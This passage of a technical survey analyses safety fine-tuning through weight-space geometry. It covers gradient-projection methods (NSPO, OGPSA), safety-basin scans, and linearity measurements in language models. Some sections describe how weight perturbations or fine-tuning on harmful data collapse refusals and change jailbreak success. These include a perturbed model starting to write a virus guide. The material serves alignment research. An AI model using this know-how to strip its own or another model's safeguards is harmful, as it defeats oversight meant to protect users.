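| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| Mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Most abilities barely changed. In mathematics, the exceptions were Llama's scores on the two harder tests, including OlympiadBench, where it lost an eighth of an already low score. Both models' scores rose on GSM8K, which also supplied the mathematics examples for K. The only loss in coding was 0.02 points for Qwen. Llama's largest loss was 2.92 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% that Niu and colleagues state in their text. AlpacaEval comes from the same project as their common-sense examples, so resemblance to the reference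 set did not prevent the loss.

DPO on safety labels alone made Llama about as safe on SORRY-Bench (14.83%) but reduced its GSM8K score to 62.55%. GRPO without a KL penalty or projection also made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the KL penalty preserved their abilities but removed much of the safety gain. This agrees with Young's theory, according to which changing an update's direction is better than shortening it.

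Other comparisons make it doubtful that invariance on the reference inputs explains the result. Niu and colleagues rebuilt K for Qwen from a single kind of example at a time. The GSM8K score was 83.17% with only code in K and 82.94% with only mathematics. Averaged over all seven ability tests, the score was 59.2% with code and 59.3% with mathematics, common sense or the mixture, compared with 58.9% for the untuned model. Loosening the eigenvalue cutoff a hundredfold, which allows ten times as much leakage, lowered the average by only 0.2 points. If protection depended on the particular inputs in K, the choice of examples should have mattered more. Different tasks may share the strongest activation directions, in which case any of these reference sets would cover most of the directions used by the other tasks.

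### What OGPSA preserved

In the main OGPSA experiment, the models were trained on example refusals and then with DPO. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, SimpleQA tests accuracy on short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Model | Version | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
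| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 |
| | Ordinary tuning | 95.53 | 0.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 |
| | OGPSA | 97.14 | 3.03 | 63.96 | 70.64 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 56.59 | 1.90 | 67.28 | 71.07 |
| | Ordinary tuning | 99.87 | 0.28 | 43.25 | 69.00 |
| | OGPSA | 94.48 | 3.28 | 57.67 | 70.00 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss on IFEval but only 60% of Llama's. The headline result, a rise in average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen, makes the improvement look broader than it is. The figures match the mean of the relative changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. SimpleQA, on which the original model scored only 3.33%, accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise. The paper advises reading the average alongside the individual scores.

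The paper also compares OGPSA with gradient projection memory (GPM), an older method that builds its protected subspace from activations. After training on example refusals, Qwen scored 1.06% on SimpleQA with GPM and 3.61% with OGPSA. On IFEval, it scored 61.92% with GPM and 63.03% with OGPSA. An activation-based constraint is stronger in theory, but here it did not preserve more of the model's abilities. The result may depend on GPM's reference data and cutoff.

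### How far the weights moved

Neither paper reports the length of its updates. Niu and colleagues say that NSPO shifted the parameters further than ordinary GRPO did, but their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions without preserving distances.

If both methods used Adam, their training settings put a rough ceiling on how far each weight moved, because a typical Adam step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate. Both papers give a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Niu and colleagues' runs took about four hours, at 85 seconds per step on Llama, or about 170 steps. With one update per step, no weight would have moved by much more than 0.00017, which is about 1% of a typical weight of size 0.02. OGPSA's runs used 10,000 examples in batches of 128, which gives 78 steps for one pass of DPO and about 234 for three passes over example refusals.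 Those step counts give ceilings of about 0.4% and 1.2% of a typical weight.

These changes are small relative to the weights themselves, so neither method's success shows that projection works for large changes. Neither paper measured the curvature along these changes, which determines whether they stayed within the range where local theory holds.

### Whether a fixed projection goes out of date

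A projection computed at the start of tuning reflects the directions that matter at that point, and these may change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the source of the Alignment Instability Condition, raises this objection in the opposite setting, where curvature can steer ordinary fine-tuning into directions that damage safety.

NSPO never recomputes its projection. If the projection were exact, the reference activations, and therefore K, would stay the same after every step. With an approximate projection, the activations can drift and K can go out of date. Niu and colleagues did not test whether recomputing K helps, but the small ability losses suggest that any drift did little harm over such short updates.

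A gradient projection goes out of date as the weights change, even if it was calculated exactly. In the three-weight network, moving to t = 1 in one step reduced the output from 1 to zero. When the same distance is split into ten equal steps and the gradient is recomputed before each, the output stays at about 0.93. OGPSA therefore refreshes its projection every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps when training on example refusals, or about 16 and 8 times per run, respectively. The table shows how Qwen's scores depended on this schedule.

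| Training | Projection | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 |
| | Fixed at the start | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 |
| | Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 |
| | Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 |
| | Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 |
| Example refusals | None | 0.79 | 57.30 | 72.00 |
| | Fixed at the start | 1.02 | 58.04 | 73.29 |
| | Every 30 steps | 3.61 | 63.03 | 73.21 |
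| | Every 5 steps | 3.68 | 61.92 | 71.36 |

On SimpleQA, a fixed projection was hardly better than no projection, and refreshing it restored the score. The pattern was the same on IFEval for example refusals but not for DPO, where refreshing every two steps gave the worst result. MMLU was highest with the fixed projection in both cases.

The SimpleQA results suggest that the reference gradients changed direction substantially within 78 steps. If so, first-order protection would stop holding during an ordinary safety-tuning run, which is evidence against a wide linear regime. But each refresh also draws a new batch of reference examples, so a refreshed projection uses many batches over a run, while a fixed one depends on a single batch and may have been poor from the start. Refreshing the projection with new batches, but always computing it at the original weights, would separate the two explanations.

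## Moving the weights in random, chosen and worst-case directions

The updates in the projection experiments probably moved each weight by no more than about 1% of its typical size. Researchers test how much further the weights can move before the model stops refusing by changing them without training and scoring the result. This method, called a landscape scan, lets them vary distance and direction separately, whereas training determines both.

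### How a scan works

A scan needs a direction d in weight space. Researchers can draw it at random, take the difference between two models' weights, or search for the most damaging direction. They then test the model at θ₀ + a·d for several positive and negative values of a, and plot the score against a.

What a means depends on the length of d. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, draw every entry of d from a normal distribution and then rescale it layer by layer:

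d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖,

where θᵢ holds the weights of layer i and the norm is the Frobenius norm. At a = 0.1, every layer has moved by 10% of its own length. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues skip the rescaling, so a is the typical size of the noise added to each weight.

No single factor converts noise per weight into a rescaled step size. Suppose the weights have a typical size of 0.01 in one layer and 0.04 in another. Noise of 0.004 per weight disturbs the first layer by 40% and the second by 10%, while a rescaled step of a = 0.1 disturbs both by 10%. Steps along a line between two models are usually not rescaled, and a = 1 covers the whole distance between the models, however short it is. Two plots can therefore show basins of equal width even when the actual distances in weight space differ by a factor of a thousand.

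### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues scanned LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They took 20 steps between a = −0.5 and a = 0.5. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase. All four models kept refusing over a range of random changes, which Peng and colleagues call the safety basin. Outside that range, attack success rose almost like a step function.

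Peng and colleagues summarise it in a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (in percent) over the scanned range. LLaMA2 scored 85.32, while Vicuna scored 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another. The score is averaged over three random directions because adding more hardly changed it, although *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 directions. VISAGE measures the depth of the basin much better than its width, because Peng and colleagues' definition leaves out every point where all attacks succeed. A model that refuses everything up to a = 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, the same as a model that does so up to a = 0.4.

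Some of the collapse at the ends of the scan comes from the scoring. At a = 0.5 and a = −0.5, LLaMA2 produced strings of unconnected words, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal. (The judge that Perin and colleagues used for LoX counted gibberish as safe instead.) But the model stayed fluent up to about 0.4 in either direction, and the loss of refusal began earlier. At a = −0.25, it solved a simple arithmetic problem but also began to write a guide to creating computer viruses. At a = 0.25, it refused the virus request but failed the arithmetic problem, claiming that the question lacked the necessary information, so a model can still refuse after its other behaviour has changed.

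The basin also depends on the prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, the VISAGE score of an older Mistral model fell from 74.11 to 20.78 with no change to its weights. Jailbreaks also changed the basin's shape. Four of six prompts designed to break LLaMA2 worked on the original model, but some versions with slightly perturbed weights resisted them much better. On plain requests, such small changes hardly affected attack success.

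One scan followed the line from the LLaMA2 base model to its chat version. Attack success was low and flat near the chat end, so an average that leans towards the chat model should keep nearly all of the chat model's refusals. This is the early safety gain that lets averaging beat a straight-line trade-off.

Peng and colleagues believed that only safety had a basin shape, because scores on three subjects of the MMLU knowledge test changed gradually and sometimes peaked away from the original weights. Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too. They attribute the disagreement to scoring. Their tests mark each generated answer right or wrong. When they scored the same kind of scan by likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the correct text, the curve was smooth.

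### Typical and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues distinguish a typical landscape, measured along random directions, from a worst-case one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed perfect up to noise of 0.001 per weight, which is 5% of a typical weight (0.02). Mathematics and general knowledge scores held steady up to 0.0015. Coding declined gradually before it collapsed, falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 74% at 0.004 and 11% at 0.0055.

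Larger models had wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion-weight one. Measured by Euclidean length, it tolerated about four times as much noise, because the length also grows with the square root of the number of weights. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-weight one.

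To check that a few random directions are representative, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples and concluded, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen's refusal score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their own scan, in which the score stayed perfect only up to 0.001. Even if the figure is right, many directions could still be harmful, and training or an attacker may find one.

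For the worst-case landscape, they used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, keeping it the same length as the random noise. Every ability had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted, so the worst-case radius must be shorter than that step, but the scan doesn't show by how much.

This prevents an exact comparison of the two radii. Chen and colleagues give the random basin of Qwen2.5-7B a radius of 251, which corresponds to noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights. That is about 25,000 times the guaranteed radius of 0.01 they also list, but the 0.01 comes from a theorem, not a measurement. If the worst-case scan used the same steps as the random one, its smallest step had a length of 42, and the measurements support only a ratio of at least 6.

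### Where fine-tuning falls

The same paper lists the Euclidean lengths of several real weight changes, so we can compare them with the random basin. The last column assumes 7 billion weights of typical size 0.02, which together have a length of about 1,700.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Share of the weights' length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.004% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 0.015% |
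| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.2% |
| Difference from its base model | 25.98 | 1.5% |
| Difference from its long-context version | 152.06 | 9% |
| Random basin | 250.99 | 15% |

The weight difference between the base Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version comes from all of the chat training, including safety tuning. It is a tenth of the length of the random basin and less than a third of one step in Peng and colleagues' scans, which sampled points 5% of the weights' length apart. An edge that looks sharp on their plots could therefore be gradual at the scale of an actual safety update.

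Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin and so preserves earlier abilities. But one of their examples, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek, is 359 from its starting point, which puts it outside the basin. More importantly, a short distance does not guarantee preserved abilities. The base model is well within 251 of the chat model, yet Chen and colleagues exclude base models from their tests because, they say, such models can't hold a conversation.

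Chen and colleagues also scanned along fine-tuning directions, and the results depended on the direction. Towards the long-context version of Qwen, which they treat as benign fine-tuning, the landscape resembled the one in a random direction. Towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, it was narrower and sharper. In the direction of ten training steps on harmful AdvBench examples, refusals collapsed quickly, while the model kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. However, they scaled each direction to the same length as the random noise. If the AdvBench scan used the update in the table, a step of 0.0005 per weight would be about 600 times as long as that update, and most of the curve would describe models far beyond the fine-tuned one.

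They also argue that benign fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise, since its purpose is to improve the model. Their results for a small GPT-2 model suggest the opposite for changes of equal length. The model's loss on web text started at 3.05 and rose to 3.07 under noise of 0.005 per weight. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, moved the weights only a hundredth as far but raised the loss to 3.51. Noise had to move the weights more than 300 times as far as fine-tuning did to cause as much damage.

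### A guarantee for the noisy model

The theorem that Chen and colleagues offer concerns a model to which someone adds fresh random noise before using it. Let p be the average score of the original model under noise of size σ per weight, with scores running from 0 to 1. After any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

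where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds in every direction and makes no assumption that the model is linear or smooth. Averaging over noise does the smoothing, because two clouds of noise whose centres lie close together contain mostly the same models.

For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score falls from 0.83 at a distance of 0.001 to 0.61 at 0.003 and 0.02 at 0.01, the radius they list. The shortest fine-tuning update in the table is seven times that radius. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

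The gap between this guarantee and the random basin comes mostly from geometry. Noise of size σ on each of n weights has a total length of about σ√n, but it typically moves the model by only about σ along any single fixed direction. With 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. Surviving the noise therefore shows that the model tolerates a large total movement, but only a very small one in each direction. The invented example with a billion weights has the same difference between random and sharp directions, and the theorem can't shrink it without information about the direction of the update.

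### A narrow basin in chosen directions

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scanned chosen directions instead of random ones. The alignment direction is the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model. The harmful direction is the weight change produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. For each direction, the paper measured the largest change that left the model safe.

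| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the result a narrow safety basin, a region that is long in the alignment direction and narrow at right angles to it. But the region may be long only going forwards, away from the base model, because the measure takes the largest safe distance on either side. Moving backwards leads to the base model, which lacks the chat model's safeguards.

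The harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. Yang, Zhang and colleagues infer that perpendicular directions are the main source of lost safety. But in a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and random directions had a similarity of only 0.0085 in their measurements. Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction harmful.

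The two basins are compatible if only a small share of the perpendicular directions are sharp. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights tolerates a move of 0.01 in a harmful direction, measured relative to the length of its weights. A random move would have to be about 840 times as long as the weights before its component in that direction reached 0.01, so one sharp direction would not show up in a random scan. If the random basin ends at 0.2, and equally sharp directions caused the failure together, about one direction in 400 would have to be sharp, or some 17 million in total. The random basin would still look the same in every random direction, because each has nearly the same small component along the sharp ones.

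The training method built on this idea, also called AsFT, penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on news classification with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in, the average share of harmful replies was 4.1% with the penalty and 21.5% without it. Accuracy on the task was about the same.

AsFT's success is weaker evidence for a corridor than it appears. If the penalty spares a single direction, and an update has a cosine similarity of 0.0006 with it, the penalty covers all but about four ten-millionths of the update's squared length. It would then be almost the same as a penalty on the length of the whole update. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did test the reverse, penalising only the part in the alignment direction, and the share of harmful replies stayed high. But that part is so small that penalising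 it should do nothing, whether or not there is a corridor. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on length would show whether it works because of a corridor or because it keeps updates small.

### What a flat floor shows

When the refusal score stays constant along a scan and then collapses, no first- or second-order expansion of the score around the original model could predict where the basin ends. A score that responded linearly to the weights would rise or fall steadily along the scan, and a quadratic response would bend from the start.

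The refusal logit behind the score may still change steadily, as it could under extrapolation. Peng and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, so in a simple two-way choice, a fall in the probability of refusal from 99% to 51% would leave the score unchanged. If the refusal logits for the 80 requests started at similar values and fell at similar rates, the model would begin to comply with most of the requests at about the same point. The plot would then show a flat floor and a sudden edge even though the logits had changed steadily.

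A linear logit can't explain a basin with two complete edges. It would fall on one side of the original model and rise on the other, so each request could succeed on only one side, and the attack success rates at a and −a could not add up to more than 100%. Chen and colleagues describe their landscapes as nearly symmetrical, with a collapse on both sides. The response must therefore become nonlinear before the far edge, though it could be linear on the basin's floor.

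Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and asked it for a plan to hack a government database. The noisy copies worded their replies differently, but all of them refused. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper stability of meaning. A threshold effect would produce the same result if the choice between two phrasings were close and the choice between refusing and complying were not, since a small change in the logits would reverse only the close choices.

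A likelihood score, such as loss, avoids the threshold. The table compares the rise in loss under random noise in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment with a parabola fitted to the rise at a noise level of 0.010.

| Noise per weight | Rise in loss | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |

The loss follows the parabola, with no flat floor, up to about 0.010, but by 0.020 it has risen twice as much as the parabola predicts. The local regime for random noise therefore ends between those values in this model, which had only 127 million weights and no safety tuning. A count of right answers or refusals could have stayed constant across the same range.

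## Direct measurements of how far the model responds linearly

Fitting a parabola to a scan shows where a second-order description breaks down, but the parabola is fitted to the same measurements it describes. A direct test uses the gradient at the starting model to predict the effect of a weight change, then compares that prediction with the network's actual response. The result does not depend on whether averaging, LoRA or projection works.

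### The kernel view of fine-tuning

If a model responds linearly, we can calculate how training on one example affects every other input. A gradient step of size η on example x′ changes the output on input x by

−ηχ·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Here χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the two gradients overlap. As long as the gradients keep their values from θ₀, K is constant, and fine-tuning amounts to fitting the training data with a fixed measure of similarity.

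In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base with 14 classification tasks and 16 or 64 training examples per label. They turned each task into a blank for the model to fill. For example, they added "It was ___" to a film review and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". They counted a task as linear if a classifier built from K reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's score, the first-order expansion recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and K did not change too much during training. Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently.

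Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and they are loose enough that an expansion can miss almost half of the improvement and still pass. The gap between the kernel classifier and the fine-tuned model also varied widely by task. With 64 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 89.2% on sentiment and the fine-tuned model 89.7%, but they scored 65.5% and 77.3% on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

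In their theory, the difference depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. If the blank resembles those the model filled in pretraining, χ is small and the weights need to change only slightly. Most of the tasks that failed had awkward prompts; one prompt was just a colon. The learning rate also matters. The kernel classifier sorted news articles by topic almost as well as the fine-tuned model, but training with Adam did not follow the linear approximation, probably because the best-scoring learning rate was large.

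If the same reasoning holds for refusal, strengthening refusals that a chat model already tends to give should stay closer to linear than teaching refusal to a base model. The size of χ for the refusal logit is 0.01 when the model refuses with probability 99%, and 0.99 when it refuses with probability 1%.

In theory, if full tuning by plain gradient descent stays linear, LoRA of high enough rank has nearly the same kernel and should produce nearly the same model. Mou and colleagues found large differences between LoRA and full tuning on safety data, which could mean that at least one of them left the linear regime. However, their LoRA runs used ten times the learning rate of full tuning, and the theorem does not establish that the ranks they used were high enough.

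### Replacing a network with its linearisation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that CLIP models do not fine-tune linearly. In a test with eight image-classification tasks, they replaced the real network with an expansion that is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of the image. The expansion classified images less accurately than the real network. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the two would have performed about equally well.

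The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for three sizes of CLIP model. The single-update columns are estimates, calculated by dividing the accuracy with all eight updates by the published ratio of combined to single-task accuracy.

| Model | Before tuning | One update, real network | One update, expansion | Eight updates, real network | Eight updates, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 93 | 70 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
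| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 94 | 76 | 75.5 | 65.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 96 | 84 | 85.1 | 75.2 |

With one update, the expansion achieves about 47% of the real network's gain in the smallest model, 54% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. The two larger models would meet Malladi and colleagues' threshold of at least half, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues treat the shortfall as a clear sign of nonlinearity. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the gain the expansion must reproduce for a model's response to count as linear.

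With all eight updates, the larger models show the same kind of shortfall as ViT-B/32, so task arithmetic relies on more than the linear effects of the updates. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the best scaling factor for each separately, so a poor choice of scale does not explain the shortfall.

The nonlinear network learns each task better than its linear expansion, but its updates interfere more when combined. Fine-tuning the expansion itself, so that training could adapt to it, and then adding the eight updates gave 76.5%, 81.3% and 88.5%, better than the nonlinear network at all three sizes.

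These updates may also have been much larger than a typical safety update. The rough estimate used for NSPO gives a maximum movement of about 0.01 per weight under the CLIP training settings, about 60 times the maximum for NSPO. CLIP's nonlinearity therefore does not imply that NSPO's updates left the linear regime.

### Weight disentanglement

Weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider the real requirement for task arithmetic, has an exact definition. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no overlap between sets, and an update τₜ scaled by αₜ. The model is disentangled if

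f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ,

and if the output equals f(x; θ₀) on inputs that belong to none of the tasks.

Linear response alone does not guarantee disentanglement. In a linear model, the effects of two updates add up. If the first update raises a score on its own inputs by 3 and the second lowers that score by 1, the total change is 2. Disentanglement would require the second update to have no effect on those inputs. In CLIP's expansion, the gradient features that represent one task are much stronger on that task's images than on another's, which keeps interference low.

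To measure how much two task updates interfere with each other, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues apply both and count how often the model's predictions on each task differ from those it makes with that task's update alone. They add the two rates and repeat the test with the updates scaled by factors α₁ and α₂ between −3 and 3. For ViT-B/32, the combined rate was low in a small region around the pretrained weights θ₀ and rose when both factors exceeded 1. The region was wider in larger models. The test doesn't give the region's radius in weight space, because each α is a multiple of its update's length.

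Pretraining seems to produce weight disentanglement. Starting from random weights, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% when fine-tuned on one task at a time, but adding the updates together gave only 5.5%, hardly better than the 5.3% before training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces disentanglement to an underlying property that also makes weight vectors orthogonal. That property is hard to impose directly, so the paper's method, OrthoReg, encourages orthogonality instead, and it improves several forms of task arithmetic.

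For safety tuning, one set of inputs would be harmful requests and the other ordinary ones. A perfectly disentangled refusal update would have no alignment tax at any size, however nonlinear its effect on harmful requests. Mou and colleagues' measurements suggest that LoRA partly achieves this, since it moved the activations for jailbreak prompts more, and those for benign prompts less, than full tuning did. But the definition requires a clean division between the sets, and a question about toxic chemicals could belong to either.

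### Nine models at one operating point

More recently, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured the linear range of nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. They first trained a rank-16 LoRA update for 300 steps on a mixture of sentiment, yes-or-no, entailment, science and sentence-completion questions. They then took measurements around the resulting point θ*, using the same procedure for all nine models and setting most of the pass marks in advance.

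Their main test moves the weights a distance σ forwards and backwards along the unit gradient ĝ of the loss L, and computes

A(σ) = |L(θ* + σĝ) + L(θ* − σĝ) − 2L(θ*)| / |L(θ* + σĝ) − L(θ* − σĝ)|.

For a purely linear loss, the numerator is zero. To second order, A is the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the linear term. At σ = 0.01, the largest σ in the main test, the median A over three runs was below 0.10 for every model, so 0.01 is a lower bound on the linear range.

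A longer scan of Pythia-410M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B followed each task's own gradient up to a distance of 1. All 15 combinations of model and task passed at 0.01, and 11 had failed by 0.3. The linear range varied a lot even within one model. For sentence completion on GPT-Neo, it extended to at least 1.

The ratio can overstate linearity because it detects only the part of the response that is the same in both directions. For example, if the loss changed like tanh σ, A would be zero at every distance, even though the true change at σ = 3 is only a third of the linear prediction. Something similar may have happened to Pythia-410M's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It was 47.5% at θ*, 73% at a distance of 0.1 downhill and 27% at the same distance uphill, and the last two figures stayed the same at larger distances, up to 1. Those two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model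 answered every question "yes" at one end and "no" at the other.

At a distance of 0.01, the loss changed 480 to 4,300 times as much along the gradient as along either of two random directions. In seven models, the curvature along the gradient was also at least 14,000 times the median curvature over 64 random directions. This is direct evidence that training moves a model in unusually sensitive directions, as the invented billion-weight example assumed.

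### How 0.01 compares with a real update

The distance of 0.01 is a Euclidean length in the entries of the LoRA matrices B and A, so it can't be compared with the lengths that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured in the full weights, such as 0.071 for fine-tuning on AdvBench. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, but a given change to A then has twice the effect. The linear range measured this way therefore depends on how training divided the update between the two matrices.

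A comparison with training in the same coordinates is possible. GPT-Neo-1.3B's LoRA matrices have 4,718,592 entries, and the learning rate was 0.0002. The first step of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, changes nearly every entry by about the learning rate, which gives a total length of

0.0002 × √4,718,592 ≈ 0.43.

One ordinary training step is thus about 43 times as long as the distance at which every model passed. The step follows the signs of the gradient's entries rather than the gradient itself, so it moves less than 0.43 along the gradient. Still, the range that all nine models share is small compared with a full training run.

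Moving by up to 0.01 along the gradient lowered the loss on the mixture of tasks by only 0.2% to 2.0%. At 0.01, accuracy changed by no more than two points in 13 of the 15 combinations. By contrast, safety tuning that raises the probability of refusal from 1% to 99% cuts the loss on that choice by more than 99%, from 4.6 to 0.01. These results establish a linear regime, but mostly for changes too small to alter what a model does.

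### Two updates instead of one

Linear response also implies that updates add up and that their order doesn't matter. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested the order by taking one gradient step on task A and then one on task B, and starting again with the steps in the opposite order.

Whichever task comes second computes its gradient at a point that the first step has already moved. If g and H are a task's gradient and Hessian at θ*, the two end points differ by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where η is the step size. Dividing by the length of the combined move gives a relative difference of ηκ, with

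κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖.

The order changes the end point by 10% once η reaches about 0.10/κ. In the same LoRA coordinates as before, the combined move at this threshold ranged from 0.00036 to 0.24, with a median of 0.018. In 15 of 41 cases it was below 0.01, where the loss along a single gradient was still close to linear. The threshold varied by up to a factor of 15 between task pairs in one model.

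κ can be large even without strong curvature. If the two gradients nearly cancel, the denominator is small, so even a slight difference between the end points makes κ large. This could easily happen with safety and helpfulness, whose gradients may conflict. The formula may also understate the problem for real training, because optimisers such as AdamW use earlier gradients in each update, which can make the order of training matter even to first order.

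Another test combined two complete updates, which is closer to model merging. Each update came from 40 training steps on one task. If h(δ) is the change that update δ makes to the activations at one layer, the error is the length of the difference between h(δ_A + δ_B) and h(δ_A) + h(δ_B), divided by the summed lengths of h(δ_A) and h(δ_B). At full strength, the error was 0.07 to 0.19 in five of the six models used to develop the tests and 0.35 in the sixth. It was 0.32 in both 7-billion-weight models, against a pass mark of 0.15. Every model passed when both updates were scaled to 0.3 of full strength.

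Part of the error came from adding B and A separately. Adding the products BA instead reduced the median error from 0.180 to 0.131, but most of the models that had failed still failed. The full-size updates therefore interact nonlinearly in several models. The measurement covers one layer and 16 sentiment prompts. Because the lengths of these updates are unknown, it gives a safe fraction of their length but not an absolute radius.

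### Why there is no single radius

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko predicted that their three limits, for a single direction, for combined updates and for the order of updates, would agree within a factor of three. This comparison was meaningless as stated, because one limit was a distance, one a fraction of an update and one a learning rate. The table shows the results that can be converted to a common scale, with the AdamW step for comparison.

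| Measurement | Euclidean length in LoRA coordinates |
|---|---|
| Loss along its gradient, all nine models | Linear to at least 0.01 |
| Loss along one task's gradient, three models | Linear to between 0.01 and more than 1 |
| Random changes | First-order ranking still good at 0.5 to 3.6 |
| Order of two updates | Changes the end point by 10% from between 0.00036 and 0.24 |
| First AdamW step, GPT-Neo-1.3B | About 0.43 |

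The linear range for random changes is long because noise of size 0.001 per entry moves the model only about 0.001 along the gradient. The random basin is wide for the same reason. When the noise was ten times as large, the first-order ranking became less accurate in all nine models.

The results did not support several of the claims they tested. One was that the gradients of the task mixture occupy a small subspace. They checked whether 32 directions could capture 90% of the variation among 32 gradients, which is always possible because 32 gradients span at most 31 directions once their mean is removed. With 256 gradients, 169 directions were needed. Another claim was that a gradient step would shift activations in the same direction as a steering vector, which is the average difference in activations between two classes of prompt. The median cosine similarity was between −0.22 and 0.22,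 below the required 0.30.

The most relevant failure was in predicting results on new data. When the same examples supplied both the curvature and the updates, the formula for κ matched the measured difference almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.002. A later test used one set of examples to estimate the curvature, a second to make the updates and a third to measure the losses. The predicted and actual differences between end points then had a median cosine similarity of only 0.043, and the predicted effects on the losses were far less accurate than predicting no effect. The test was formally invalid because 61% of the cases needed a step size outside the permitted range, but these results come from the remaining cases.

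The encouraging results for single updates have the same limitation, because the gradient and the loss were computed on the same 32 examples. An accurate expansion on those examples shows that the response to a weight change is locally linear, but not that a gradient from one set of harmful prompts predicts what will happen on another set.

### A task subspace that moves

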